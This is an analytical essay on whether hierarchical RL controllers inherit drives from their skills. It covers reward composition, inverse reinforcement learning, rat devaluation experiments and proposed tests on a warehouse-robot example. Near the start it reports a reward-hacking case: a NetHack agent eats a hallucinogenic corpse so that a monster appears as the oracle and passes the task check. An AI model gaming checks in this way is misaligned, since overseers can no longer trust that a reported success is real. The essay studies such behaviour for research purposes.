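The best-known warning about adding an intrinsic reward to a task reward comes from work on the dungeon game NetHack. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens." They trained a reward model on Llama 2's preferences and used that model's output as an intrinsic reward for a game-playing agent, either alone or added to the reward for a task.

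An agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. It fought more monsters and survived longer, much as a careful human player would. An agent trained on both the reward and the score used the same fighting ability to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner.

In one task, the agent earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With both rewards, it succeeded in about 30% of games, while earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster appeared as the oracle, and the game's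 check counted the task as complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour separately can produce misaligned behaviour together. The agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find the trick.

The details suggest that this elaborate behavior was aimed at the 50 points of task reward, rather than being a drive that survived from the intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward gave the agent the ability to fight and stay alive, and the agent used that ability to collect the task reward in a way nobody intended. Potential-based shaping would not prevent this, because a hallucinated oracle earns the same 50 points as a real one. The shaping theorem preserves whatever behavior is optimal for the task reward as written, even if that behavior exploits a loophole.

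The finding is also fragile. When the researchers changed the check so that hallucinating agents couldn't succeed, the agent still did well, though less often. When they reworded the language model's instructions without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle. The agent also has no separate controller that calls finished skills. A single policy learned from the sum of the two rewards throughout, so the experiment is better evidence about adding rewards than about handing finished skills to a controller.

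### Shared weights and leftover values

An intrinsic objective can also remain in a network's learned weights after its reward is gone. Weights can be shared in several ways, some of which don't involve the controller. Gehring and colleagues stored all 31 skills in a single set of weights but trained a separate controller for each task, so whatever the skills had in common did not reach the controllers that chose among them.

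In other systems the controller starts as a copy of something from the earlier phase. *SkillTree* (2024) first learns a decision tree that serves as a default way of choosing skills, then copies its parameters into a controller with the same structure. It also penalises the controller for departing from the default. If such a controller kept favouring a skill, the copied parameters and the continuing penalty would both be possible causes.

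*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (2020) includes a comparison that starts the controller from the learned default but leaves out the penalty afterwards. The controller quickly moved away from its starting point, and learning slowed substantially. This suggests that a copied preference fades soon after the pressure behind it ends. However, the learning algorithm also rewarded the controller for spreading its choices as evenly as possible over all skills, which pushed it away from the default. A copied preference might last longer without that reward.

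Value estimates are a more direct channel, since the controller uses them to rank its choices. Starting a task with the critic from skill training, as Eysenbach and colleagues did for single skills, carries its old value estimates into the new task. The shaping theorem helps here too, because *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that, within its conditions, adding a fixed potential is equivalent to starting with different value estimates. A robot that starts by overrating the window by 3 points should therefore end up with the same best policy as one that doesn't, if it keeps learning about all its choices.

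That last condition is easy to break. Suppose the robot's estimate for the window starts at 10 instead of 7. The window route then looks worth 7, so it beats the direct route's 6. Each visit removes a tenth of the error. After four visits the error is down to 1.97, the window route looks worth 5.97, and the robot switches to the direct route. It then stops visiting the window, so the error stops shrinking. The robot now takes the better route but still overrates the window by almost 2 points. If a spill later makes the direct route cost one point more, the robot returns to the window route and needs seven more visits before it switches back. While the error lasts it works like a drive, though occasional exploration would gradually remove it.

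The task can also change the skills. *Learning Transferable Motor Skills with Hierarchical Latent Mixture Policies* (2021) tests agents whose skills keep changing while they learn a task. If earlier training had packed the skills closely together, the agents needed a penalty to hold each skill near its original form, probably because the skills otherwise drifted until they overlapped. With more widely spaced skills, varying the strength of this penalty from 0.01 to 100 made no difference. For the warehouse robot, this kind of drift could mean that the skill labelled "window" no longer takes it there, so a controller that kept calling the skill would show at most a preference for the label.

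All of these comparisons measure how well or how quickly an agent learns its task. They show that weights and estimates carry over and that training can erase them. They weren't designed to test whether a large shared network might leave a controller with a lasting preference for what its skills were trained to achieve, and there is little evidence for this route.

### Passing on safety deliberately

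Sometimes designers want part of a skill's objective to reach later tasks. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from a crowd of users who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. In one of their simulations, each user wants a ball to go to a different corner, but all of them want it to avoid six hazardous areas. The preferences come from programmed reward functions rather than real people. Later tasks send the ball to arbitrary places, with no penalty for entering the hazardous areas.

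Lin and Brown show that learning one reward from all the preferences and adding it to the reward for a new task brings in an unwanted goal along with the wanted one, as the window bonus did. The learned reward ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also reflects the users' own goals. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward favoured that group's goal, and agents trained on the combined reward did well mainly on tasks that resembled that goal.

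The paper's own method turns the preferences into skills, each representing one kind of user. The skills are then frozen, and a controller learns to combine them using the new task reward. The table gives averages over six simulated environments. Task reward is scaled so that a method with access to the true safety rules scores 1, and violations are scaled so that an agent trained on task reward alone scores 1.

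| Training for the new task | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone, any action allowed | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Frozen skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Frozen skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| True safety rules available | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The agents were safer mainly because the controller could choose only from a restricted menu of skills. The agent in the top row learned from the same task reward and recorded data, and the main difference is that it could take any action. Commitment to a skill can't explain the result, because the controller was free to switch skills at every step. A default also contributes, but less. Each skill corresponds to a point in a continuous space, and a penalty keeps the controller near the points that were common in training, since a point far from them might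 produce any behaviour. Weakening this penalty made the agents slightly less safe and improved their task reward, but they remained far safer than the agent in the top row.

If every skill avoids unsafe actions, any sequence of them does too, provided a safe way to continue exists whenever one skill hands over to the next. For imperfect skills, Lin and Brown bound the expected number of violations in a run by mδ/K, where m is the number of skill segments, δ is the largest shortfall of any skill from its own optimum, and K is the penalty for one violation. The formula has no term for the controller's preferences. With 10 segments, a shortfall of 5 and a penalty of 100, the bound is 0.5 violations per run.

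The inheritance is incomplete and can lower task performance. In the world with the hazardous areas, 17% and 7% of the violations remained with the two versions, compared with about 4% with the method that had the true rules. In a small language test, where an agent chose between pairs of responses, the skills removed all harmful choices but lowered the task score from 0.95 to 0.75.

When the researchers flipped some of the preference labels at random, the agents became less safe while their task reward hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the controller's own objective did not include safety. It kept using the skills for the task without compensating for their new faults. The safety comes from the skills and lasts only as long as the controller has no other way to act. If the controller regained the full range of actions and trained further on the same reward, that reward would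 favor behaving like the agent in the top row.

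## Tests that would tell the two readings apart

Suppose the warehouse gets a new layout, with the parcel shelf beside the north window, 3 steps from the delivery bay. In each round, a robot starts at the bay, fetches a parcel and brings it back, which takes 6 steps and earns 10 − 6 = 4 points. Two robots take turns on the floor. One robot's controller values only the task reward, so v, the extra weight on the window, is 0. The other's also values reaching the window, at 5 points for the first visit in each round. Both robots call the window skill, pick up a parcel and return. Their logs will match step for step, however long the operators record them, because fetching a parcel always takes the robot to the window.

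### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, so it has to assume something about how the agent turns a reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner, but "decision rule" is a clearer name because the link need not predict anything. They proved that for any policy and any reward, some decision rule turns that reward into that policy, because one possible rule produces that policy whatever the reward is.

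All four pairs in the table below produce the robots' behaviour. The last column gives the route each pair would lead to if the operators moved the shelf to the south wall, 2 steps from the bay and 3 from the window.

| Decision rule | Reward | Shelf by the window | Shelf by the south wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best plan | 10 per delivery, −1 per step | Window | South wall |
| Pick the best plan | The same, plus 5 for the window | Window | Window, then south wall |
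| Always call the window skill | Anything at all | Window | Window |
| Pick the worst plan | −10 per delivery, +1 per step | Window | South wall |

Moving the shelf separates the robot that values only deliveries from the one that also values the window. But a robot that always calls the window skill also sets off north. The bottom row will match the top row in every warehouse, because the worst plan under the reversed reward is the best plan under the original. So watching the robot in more places doesn't guarantee an answer.

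Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. No pair can be much shorter than the policy it produces, and the rule "always call the window skill", paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is only slightly longer than that policy. Reversing both the rule and the reward adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic description of an agent with limited foresight and particular weaknesses is longer. This part of the argument is less secure than the one-line proof because it depends on which programming language counts as reasonable.

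Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring a person's reward requires assumptions that observation can't supply. With a robot, engineers also know that training adjusted the controller towards higher reward. This rules out the bottom row, but it doesn't rule out a robot that always calls the window skill, because training can produce that habit.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) later studied what behaviour reveals when the decision rule is known. One agent they considered is noisy and picks more valuable actions more often. They proved that this agent's full policy in one environment determines its reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping, which matters little here because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour in that environment.

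The other kind moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the window skill reaches the window 90% of the time and gets stuck otherwise. A call to the skill is then worth 9 points both to a controller that receives 10 points for arriving and to one that receives 9 points for setting off, regardless of the outcome. The first controller values reaching the window and the second values calling the skill, but their choices don't reveal the difference. If pallets make the skill fail half the time, the call is worth 5 points to the first controller and still 9 to the second.

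The behavior of an agent that always picks the best action reveals less about v than the behavior of a noisy one. With the shelf by the south wall, the route past the window scores 4 points less than the direct route, so any v below 4 has no effect on which route this agent takes.

A reward that fits an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment may be badly wrong in another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the error can be as large as their measure of distance between rewards allows, even if the two environments differ in a single state. But changing the environment can also distinguish two candidate rewards, if they predict different behaviour in the new one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier proofs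 that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to tell rewards apart. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment where the best behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. In the warehouse, moving the shelf reveals whether v is above or below 4, but repainting the floor would reveal nothing about it.

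The apparent conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann comes from different assumptions. Villin and colleagues assume an expert that works out its best policy afresh in each environment, with a known amount of noise, and their error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that. A controller that acts from habit breaks this assumption. A good test therefore has to change the environment in a way that matters to the two readings and check that the controller can respond to the change.

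### Seven interventions

In all seven tests below, the window no longer helps with the task. The last column lists other explanations for a result that looks like a drive.

| Test | Affordance reading (v = 0) | Drive reading (v > 0) | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move the shelf | Trips to the window stop | Trips continue if v exceeds their cost | Habit; a model that still predicts parcels at the window; no skill that leads elsewhere |
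| 2. Lengthen the detour | The robot refuses any detour that costs points | The robot accepts detours that cost less than v | Habit; a model that underestimates the cost; a default that favours the skill |
| 3. Offer a free choice without task reward | The window is no more popular than similar places | The robot prefers the window | Habit; a model that still predicts parcels; a menu with few other destinations |
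| 4. Restore single moves and allow interruption | The robot takes the shorter route and drops the skill midway | The robot still goes to the window | Habit; values learned under the old menu |
| 5. Delete the skill | The robot makes no effort to reach the window | The robot gets there by other means | A model that still predicts parcels; other routes that happen to pass the window |
| 6. Let a new action lead to the window | The new action becomes no more frequent | The robot learns to prefer the new action | A model that still predicts parcels; unequal practice |
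| 7. Read and edit the value signal | Equal task reward gives equal estimates | The estimate is higher for the window, and lowering it changes the choice | A wrong prediction of task reward; damage from the edit |

### Moving the shelf

In the devaluation test, the operators move the shelf to the south wall after training and watch where the robot goes. Going straight there and back takes 4 steps and earns 6 points. A detour past the window takes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 steps and earns 2. The controller with v at 5 values the detour at 7 points, so its robot takes it, while the robot with v at 0 goes straight to the shelf. If v were 3, the detour would be worth only 5 points and the robot would skip it, so this layout can't reveal a weak drive.

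The classic version of the test comes from rat experiments in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For one group, the experimenters then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Over several pairings, these rats came to eat fewer pellets. Another group received both pellets and injections, but not together. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came.

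This design depends on withholding the pellets. If each press had produced one, the rats might have stopped pressing simply because pressing now had an unpleasant result. Without pellets, they could not learn this during the test. Rats for which the pellets had been paired with illness still pressed less than the others, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. The comparison group rules out general effects of being ill.

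In the standard interpretation, an animal that keeps pressing in such a test is acting out of habit. But a later experiment shows that whether behavior looks like habit can depend on which action the experimenter measures. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in a fixed order for a sugar solution. Half learned to press first and half to pull first. After a single session with the sugar, some rats received lithium chloride at once and others six hours later, too late to connect it with the taste. The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats injected at once performed the final action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. When the sugar was available again, they soon did less of both.

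In a second experiment, every rat had the injection straight after training. Half then tasted the sugar again before the test, and these rats did the opening action less than rats that had tasted only water. The extra taste did not affect the final action. Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the reward respond directly to its loss of value, while earlier ones respond only after the animal has experienced the new value.

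A controller calls a skill at the start of a chain, several steps before any parcel. If robots resembled these rats, a robot that had never encountered the window without a shelf might keep calling the skill at first, even if it had neither a drive nor a fixed habit. The operators should therefore let it visit the window with the shelf removed before the test. They should also record separately whether it calls the skill and what it does on arrival.

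### A controller that cannot respond

Many trained controllers are less flexible than the rats. For example, a delivery robot might choose its skills with a network that receives a camera image and whose weights no longer change. If the engineers then reduce the reward for a delivery from 10 points to 0, the robot goes on delivering, whether v is 0 or 5, because the change doesn't affect the network. A controller that neither observes the reward nor plans with it can't respond when the reward changes, so its persistence is no evidence of a drive.

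Moving a shelf is different because the camera can see it. But if the shelf stood by the window throughout training, nothing taught the network to base its choice on the shelf rather than on, say, the pattern of light on the floor. It might then ignore the move for reasons unrelated to what it values.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By that definition, a network with fixed weights may not qualify on its own, although the network together with its training process does. In animals, a test can miss this kind of adaptation if it ends too early. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had learned which of two levers to press for pellets after each signal. Some of the rats then learned to avoid the pellets, but they kept pressing the correct lever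 at the normal rate while no pellets came. They pressed less than the other rats only once pellets came again.

The controller therefore needs a chance to respond, and designers can provide one in three ways.

Some controllers receive their goal as an input, so the operators can change the instruction. *EVOKE (2026)* tests language models this way, on games they had not trained on. It uses 812 pairs of goals. Both goals in a pair come with the same situation, history and available actions, but no action helps with both. A model passes only if it ranks a useful action first under each goal, and choosing the action that suits the other goal counts as a "habitual error". The starting model passed 19.5% of the pairs, and more than half its errors were habitual. In the warehouse, the operators would put parcels at both places and order one from the window, then one from the south wall. A robot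 that went to the window for both orders might have a habit or a drive, but the operators would know that it had been given the goal each time.

If the controller is a planner, the cleanest remedy is for the operators to update its option models with the shelf's new position, without changing its values, and let it replan. If it still visits the window, the preference must come from its values or from a lack of alternatives.

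Other controllers have to relearn, which takes time. Suppose the controller's estimate starts at 4 points for going by the window and at 0 for the untried direct route. Each try of a route removes a tenth of the error in its estimate, and the controller tries the direct route one round in twenty. A robot with v at 0 switches to the direct route after about 80 rounds. By then, four tries have raised the estimate for the direct route to 2.06, and the estimate for the window route has fallen to about 2. If the window itself gives the controller 5 points every round, the estimate for that route settles at 7 and the robot never switches permanently. The two robots behave almost identically for the first 50 rounds.

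Relearning can also erase the preference the test is meant to detect. If the 5 points are only a leftover in the controller's estimates, relearning will gradually remove them, and their disappearance won't show that the preference was never there. Operators should therefore replan before relearning where they can, and record the whole course of relearning.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for artificial agents but have not yet run it. One copy of an agent trains briefly to respond to cues for reward, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. They test both copies without feedback and check whether the agents know which response earns which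 outcome.

These tests are meant to separate two explanations of compulsive behaviour. If habits have grown too strong, only the copy with long training should persist, and it should still predict correctly what its actions lead to. If the agent is poor at using outcomes to guide its choices, both copies should persist and their predictions should be patchy. Neither explanation involves a drive, but the same design could include one. A controller with a drive should keep going to the window even when it correctly predicts that this no longer leads to a parcel.

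### Raising the price and removing it

The robot loses a point for each extra step. To measure v, the operators put up barriers that gradually lengthen the route past the window but leave the direct route unchanged. If v is 5, the robot takes detours that lose it 2 or 4 points but not one that loses it 6. Its break-even loss is therefore between 4 and 6 points, and adding a small penalty at the window, in fractions of a point, would narrow that range. If v is 0, the robot takes none of the detours.

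With a noisy controller, the operators look for the penalty at which the robot takes the detour half the time. If its odds of taking the detour are e^(v − penalty), a robot with v = 5 takes it 73% of the time when the penalty is 4 points, 50% at 5 points and 27% at 6 points.

A controller acting from habit has no stable limit on how many points it will give up. If its weights are fixed, it may give up any number, and if it is still learning, it may give up many for a while and later refuse to lose even 1. A genuine v should give the same break-even loss on repeated tests, once the controller has had time to learn the new distances. If the controller is a planner, the operators also need to check that its option model predicts the loss correctly.

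A default that favours the window skill also increases the number of points the robot appears willing to give up to reach the window. If the default has the same effect as a bonus of 2.20 points, a robot with v at 5 breaks even when it gives up 7.20 points. To separate the default from v, the operators can swap the destinations, so that the old window skill leads to the loading dock and the dock skill leads to the window. After the swap, the default still favours the old window skill, while v still applies to reaching the window.

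The price test works only if the robot can't collect v repeatedly. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents (2026)* describes an agent given a bonus for visiting a checkpoint, to imitate compulsive checking. Below a certain bonus size, the agent ignored the bonus and did its task normally. Above it, the agent only collected the bonus, and its success at the task fell to zero. No bonus size produced intermediate behavior. In the warehouse, the threshold would be the 2 points the robot loses by stepping out and back, so a sudden collapse in task success would show how many points a repeat visit loses but little about how much a single visit is worth.

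In a free-choice test, the operators remove the parcels and the penalty for each step, then let the robot go anywhere. Once it has learned that there are no parcels, a controller with v at 0 has no reason to prefer the window to any other place. One with v even slightly above 0 should go there more often, so this test can detect a drive too weak to make the robot take a one-step detour.

As alternatives to the window, the operators can include the loading dock, which another discovered skill reaches, and an ordinary corner. If the robot prefers only the window, the window's past usefulness is the likely cause, but if it also prefers the dock to the corner, a preference may be left over from skill discovery. The robot needs an equally easy way to reach the corner, or the comparison will reflect which skills it has rather than which places it prefers.

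Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave deep reinforcement learning agents a free choice between two objects. The agents had first learned from images to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Brown and Young then put them in new mazes and recorded which object they reached first, or whether they reached neither within 200 steps. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects. Counting the failures helps distinguish agents that choose an object from those that occasionally wander into one.

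They also checked whether the choices formed a consistent ranking. They estimated a score for each object from some of the pairs and used the scores to predict the choices in the rest. The predictions picked the more popular object about 90% of the time. A consistent ranking across new mazes is hard to explain as a fixed sequence of moves. But the agents couldn't learn during the test, so the ranking might reflect features they had already learned to move towards. The agents also had no separate controller to choose among skills, so the design would need adapting before it could provide evidence about v.

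### Restoring the controller's choices

An agent with a restricted set of choices can also appear to have a drive. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that wrong assumptions about an agent's available choices can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward. To avoid this mistake, a test should restore the single moves, give the controller time to learn where they lead, and let it stop a skill at any step.

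Interrupting the skill also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the robot has taken two of the three steps to the window when the operators move the shelf to the south wall. If it turns round at once, it needs 4 more steps to collect and deliver a parcel, and earns 6 points from there. If it finishes the skill first, it needs 6 more steps and earns 4 points. Going on to the window therefore loses only 2 points, compared with 4 for the full detour from the bay. A controller with v at 0 would turn round, but one with v at 3 would carry on, although it would have refused the detour at the start.

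Old values can distort this test too, because a controller that learned under the restricted menu needs practice with the single moves to update its estimates. If the visits stop after some practice, the restricted menu was the cause. If they continue, the operators can rule out both the restricted menu and commitment.

### Taking away the familiar action

Deleting the skill is a harder test for the controller. With the shelf at the south wall, the operators remove the window skill from the menu but leave the single moves. A controller without a drive uses those moves to fetch parcels, while one that values the window enough to justify the detour uses them to build a new route north, or tries another skill that ends near the window.

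A robot that fails to reach the window may not value it, or may not know how to get there, so the operators need to measure its ability separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models (2025)* compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully, on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (full use). Suppose the robot, without its skill, reaches the window in 80% of rounds when a parcel is there, and in 10% when it moves at random. With no parcel and nothing else to do, it reaches the window in 45% of rounds. It is then using half of its ability to get there, since (45 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.5. Reaching it in 12% of rounds would suggest that the outcome hardly mattered to the controller.

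In the last purely behavioural test, the operators install two buttons that the robot has never used. One starts a conveyor belt that carries the robot to the window, and the other starts a belt that carries it just as far to a plain corner. Neither trip leads to a parcel. If reaching the window is valuable to the controller, it should gradually learn to press the window button more often. On the affordance reading, it has no reason to learn to prefer either button.

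These two tests separate a drive from a habit better than moving the shelf does. A habit is tied to a choice that training has already strengthened, such as calling the window skill at the start of a round. That choice is still available when the shelf moves, so a robot with a habit and a robot with a drive both go north. Once the operators delete the skill, a robot can't act on a habit of calling it, but a controller that values the window still has a reason to look for another way there. The new buttons have no history of reward, so any preference for one of them has to come from what it leads to.

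The separation isn't perfect. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents (2026)* notes that the same action may come from habit, a goal or both, and that newer theories attribute habits to repetition instead of reward. If repetition is enough, a robot that happened to press the window button more often at the start might form a habit of pressing it. Making the robot press each button equally often before it chooses freely would prevent this. Swapping the belts afterwards gives a further check, because a controller with a drive should change buttons.

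Old expectations are harder to rule out. If the controller still estimates the window at 7 points because parcels used to be there, that estimate can strengthen the new button just as a drive would. The operators should first take the robot to the window many times with no parcels there. If each visit corrects a tenth of the error, the estimate falls to 0.85 after 20 visits and 0.07 after 44. If the window button still gains strength after that, something in the controller other than the old estimate must be supplying the value.

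A negative result is also hard to interpret unless the controller can learn from its own valuation. Some learning methods strengthen actions only in response to an outside reward. Here that reward is zero for both buttons, so a controller trained this way couldn't learn to prefer one of them even if its existing choices favoured the window. For these controllers, deleting the skill is the more useful test.

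*Do bots feel bad? (2026)* proposes a similar experiment on language models, with an internal signal in place of the window. It uses a direction in a model's internal activity, the "functional welfare axis", that may register how well the model is doing. A model would explore an unfamiliar maze, in which it should seek gold and avoid mould, without any reward for its moves. After each move, the experimenters would push its activity up or down along this axis. They would then stop pushing and check whether the model did better than one that had never been pushed. An improvement would suggest that the signal can reinforce choices by itself. The equivalent in the warehouse would be to trigger whatever signal normally accompanies arrival at the window, without taking the robot there.

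### Reading and editing the value signal

Many controllers internally estimate the value of each choice, and these estimates may show a preference that behaviour leaves unclear. To test whether the window itself adds value, the operators need two choices with the same expected task reward, only one of which leads to the window. They could put parcels at both the window and the loading dock, each 3 steps from the bay, so that either trip earns 4 points. A controller with v at 0 should estimate both trips at about 4, and one with v at 5 should estimate the window trip at about 9.

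The operators should record the estimate of future reward before the robot sets off. Once the robot reaches the window, it has already received the extra 5 points for that round, so the estimate needn't include them. If the controller also predicts task reward, the operators should check that prediction separately, because a controller that predicts two parcels at the window will give the window a higher estimate even without a drive.

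A higher estimate alone doesn't show that the signal affects behaviour. In many learning methods, one network estimates value during training and another chooses the actions. The value network may play no part in the choice after training, in which case changing its output wouldn't change what the robot does. The operators therefore need to find a signal that is used by the part of the controller that chooses actions, lower it for the window and offer the detour again. If the robot stops going to the window, the signal was contributing to its choice. The operators could also raise the signal for the dock to make the robot go there, but this is less informative because it shows only that they can create a preference.

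Edits can also do general damage. Schulz and Scheuber list this among the explanations experimenters must rule out, by checking that unrelated abilities are intact. If a robot stops visiting the window but also drops parcels and bumps into walls, the operators learn very little from the edit. An edit of the same size to an unrelated signal is a useful comparison.

Their proposal also suggests a direct test for habits. If a controller has separate parts for responding to a familiar cue and for evaluating outcomes, experimenters can silence the part that responds to the cue. A habitual robot should then start responding to the shelf's new position, while a robot with a drive should keep visiting the window. Schulz and Scheuber point out that this works only if experimenters can tell the parts apart, which may be difficult in a single large network.

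*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model, because both approaches rest on prior assumptions about what a goal is. The tests above measure something narrower, which is how many points of task reward one controller will give up for one named outcome. But deciding which internal signal counts as the controller's value estimate still requires interpretation. One way to check that choice is to edit the signal and then repeat the test that deducts points for the detour. If a robot normally stops taking the detour when it loses 5 points, lowering the signal by 2 points should make it stop at 3.

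## What experiments on trained agents and people have found

Running these tests in full requires an agent that discovers its skills without a task, a separate controller that then learns a task with them, and a moment when one skill's outcome stops being useful. None of the experiments below has all three. Each comes close to one or two of the tests, and its results could have other explanations.

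### One network steering another

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, built an agent whose skills and controller are clearly separate. The agent must step on coloured squares in a set order. In one environment, it moves around a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours and four walls. In the other, it moves a simulated four-legged ant across a four-by-four grid with four colours, setting the torque at each of the ant's eight joints. Stepping on a colour out of turn ends the attempt. The agent earns 1 point for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise.

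The researchers began with a sequence model, a network that predicts what comes next in a record, much as a language model predicts the next word. The records showed what expert agents observed and did as they worked through shorter sequences of subgoals, but included no rewards or stated goals. Predicting an expert's next move well requires inferring where the expert is heading, and the model did this to some extent. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified the expert's current subgoal, out of four, about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers on.

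Kobayashi and colleagues then froze this model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which changes the model's activity while it runs. If e is the list of activations at the middle of the network, the change is

e ← e + Ue

where U is a matrix of numbers. One matrix makes the model walk to blue and another makes it walk to red. The researchers call these matrices "internal controllers", but in this agent they do the job of skills, because each can be called as a unit and keeps working for many steps.

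The metacontroller stores the current skill as a short code z of eight numbers, from which a decoder computes U. A switching unit determines how far the code changes at each step:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

Here z̃_t is a newly proposed code and β_t lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one number in the code is 0.2 and its proposed value is 1. If β_t is 0.02, the number moves to 0.216 and the skill stays almost the same. If β_t is 0.9, it moves to 0.92 and the agent switches to a new skill.

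The metacontroller learned by helping the frozen model predict the experts' moves. During this phase it received the whole record, including the future, because the first few steps towards red may be the same as the first few towards green. The switching unit received only the past, so that it would still work later, when the future was unavailable. A penalty limited how much information the code could carry, which favoured keeping one code for a long stretch. After training, β mostly stayed near 0 and jumped to about 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, although nobody had marked those moments in the records.

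In the final phase, the researchers replaced the part that proposes codes with a new policy, which is the controller in the sense used so far. The policy picks a code, which runs until the switching unit triggers another choice.

| Phase | What learns | What stays fixed | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sequence model | Nothing | Experts' moves and observations |
| Skill discovery | Metacontroller | Sequence model | Experts' moves, with a limit on the code |
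| Task training | Policy that picks codes | Sequence model, decoder, switching unit | Task reward |

The test tasks were longer than anything in the records and put the subgoals in new orders. The grid task had a sequence of 12 colours, compared with at most 6 in the records, and the ant had to make moves between colours that no expert had demonstrated. The pretrained model would complete such a task about once in a million attempts if it varied its single actions at random, so ordinary fine-tuning hardly ever produced a reward and failed. The agent that picked codes reached a high success rate. An agent that had to pick a new code at every step did fairly well at first but couldn't build on its early successes.

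Freezing the sequence model mattered a great deal. When it was trained together with the metacontroller, the metacontroller usually ended up switching only once, at the very start of the record, and the resulting agent almost never succeeded on the test tasks. The researchers think that pretraining had already organised the model's activity around subgoals, and that joint training lost this structure.

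The design also blocks several ways a skill's objective could reach the controller. The skills and the controller share no weights that are still being trained. The learning algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the batch average and has no critic, so there is no old critic for the controller to inherit. The remaining influences are a menu that contains only codes and a switching unit that makes the controller stay with each choice. Both can shape behaviour without giving the controller a preference.

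### Whether a goal lasts when nothing calls it

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the codes one at a time on the ant. They let it wander with random codes, noted which codes were active when it reached a given colour, and then applied those codes in new layouts. Switching to a "go to blue" code at step 30, when the ant might already be walking somewhere else, raised the share of runs that reached the intended colour from 23% to 36%. Another test used a move that no expert had made, from colour 0 straight to colour 1. Applying the code for colour 1 when the ant had just reached colour 0 raised the share of runs that made this move from 10% to 24%.

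So a code can make an agent start pursuing an outcome in situations other than those the code came from, though it fails more often than it succeeds. Like raising the warehouse robot's signal for the loading dock, this is limited evidence about drives because the experimenter created the pursuit.

In the runs without the code, the ant still reached the intended colour 23% of the time, because the sequence model had learned from agents that walked to colours and keeps behaving like them when nothing steers it. So even without an active skill, the ant tends to go to some places more than others. It gets these tendencies from imitation, before any controller has learned anything.

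A goal might keep influencing the ant for a while after the controller has switched to another. By the equation for z, a switch with β at 1 leaves nothing of the old code, but the sequence model also carries a memory of what the ant has done, and it learned to infer goals from exactly that kind of history. After twenty steps towards blue, the model might go on favouring blue simply because it predicts that the walk will continue. This influence would weaken as later steps pointed elsewhere, so it would be closer to inertia than to a drive. An experimenter could measure it by removing the code halfway and comparing the ant with another that had arrived at the same spot, in the same posture, on its way to a different colour. The code-injection tests instead measure how often the new code takes effect.

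The task results are weak evidence of what the controller values, because every colour was useful. The ant's test sequence used all four colours and the grid's used all eight, so a skill could lead to a colour out of turn but never to an irrelevant one. A controller that liked blue for its own sake might still wait to reach it in turn. Suppose completing the sequence is worth 1 point and reaching blue is worth an extra v points. If the controller goes to blue early, it is certain to reach it but the attempt ends, so it gets v. If it waits, it has a 90% chance of reaching blue in turn and an 80% chance of completing the sequence, so it can expect 0.9v + 0.8. Going early is better only if v is above 8, so a controller that valued blue at 5 points would still follow the sequence.

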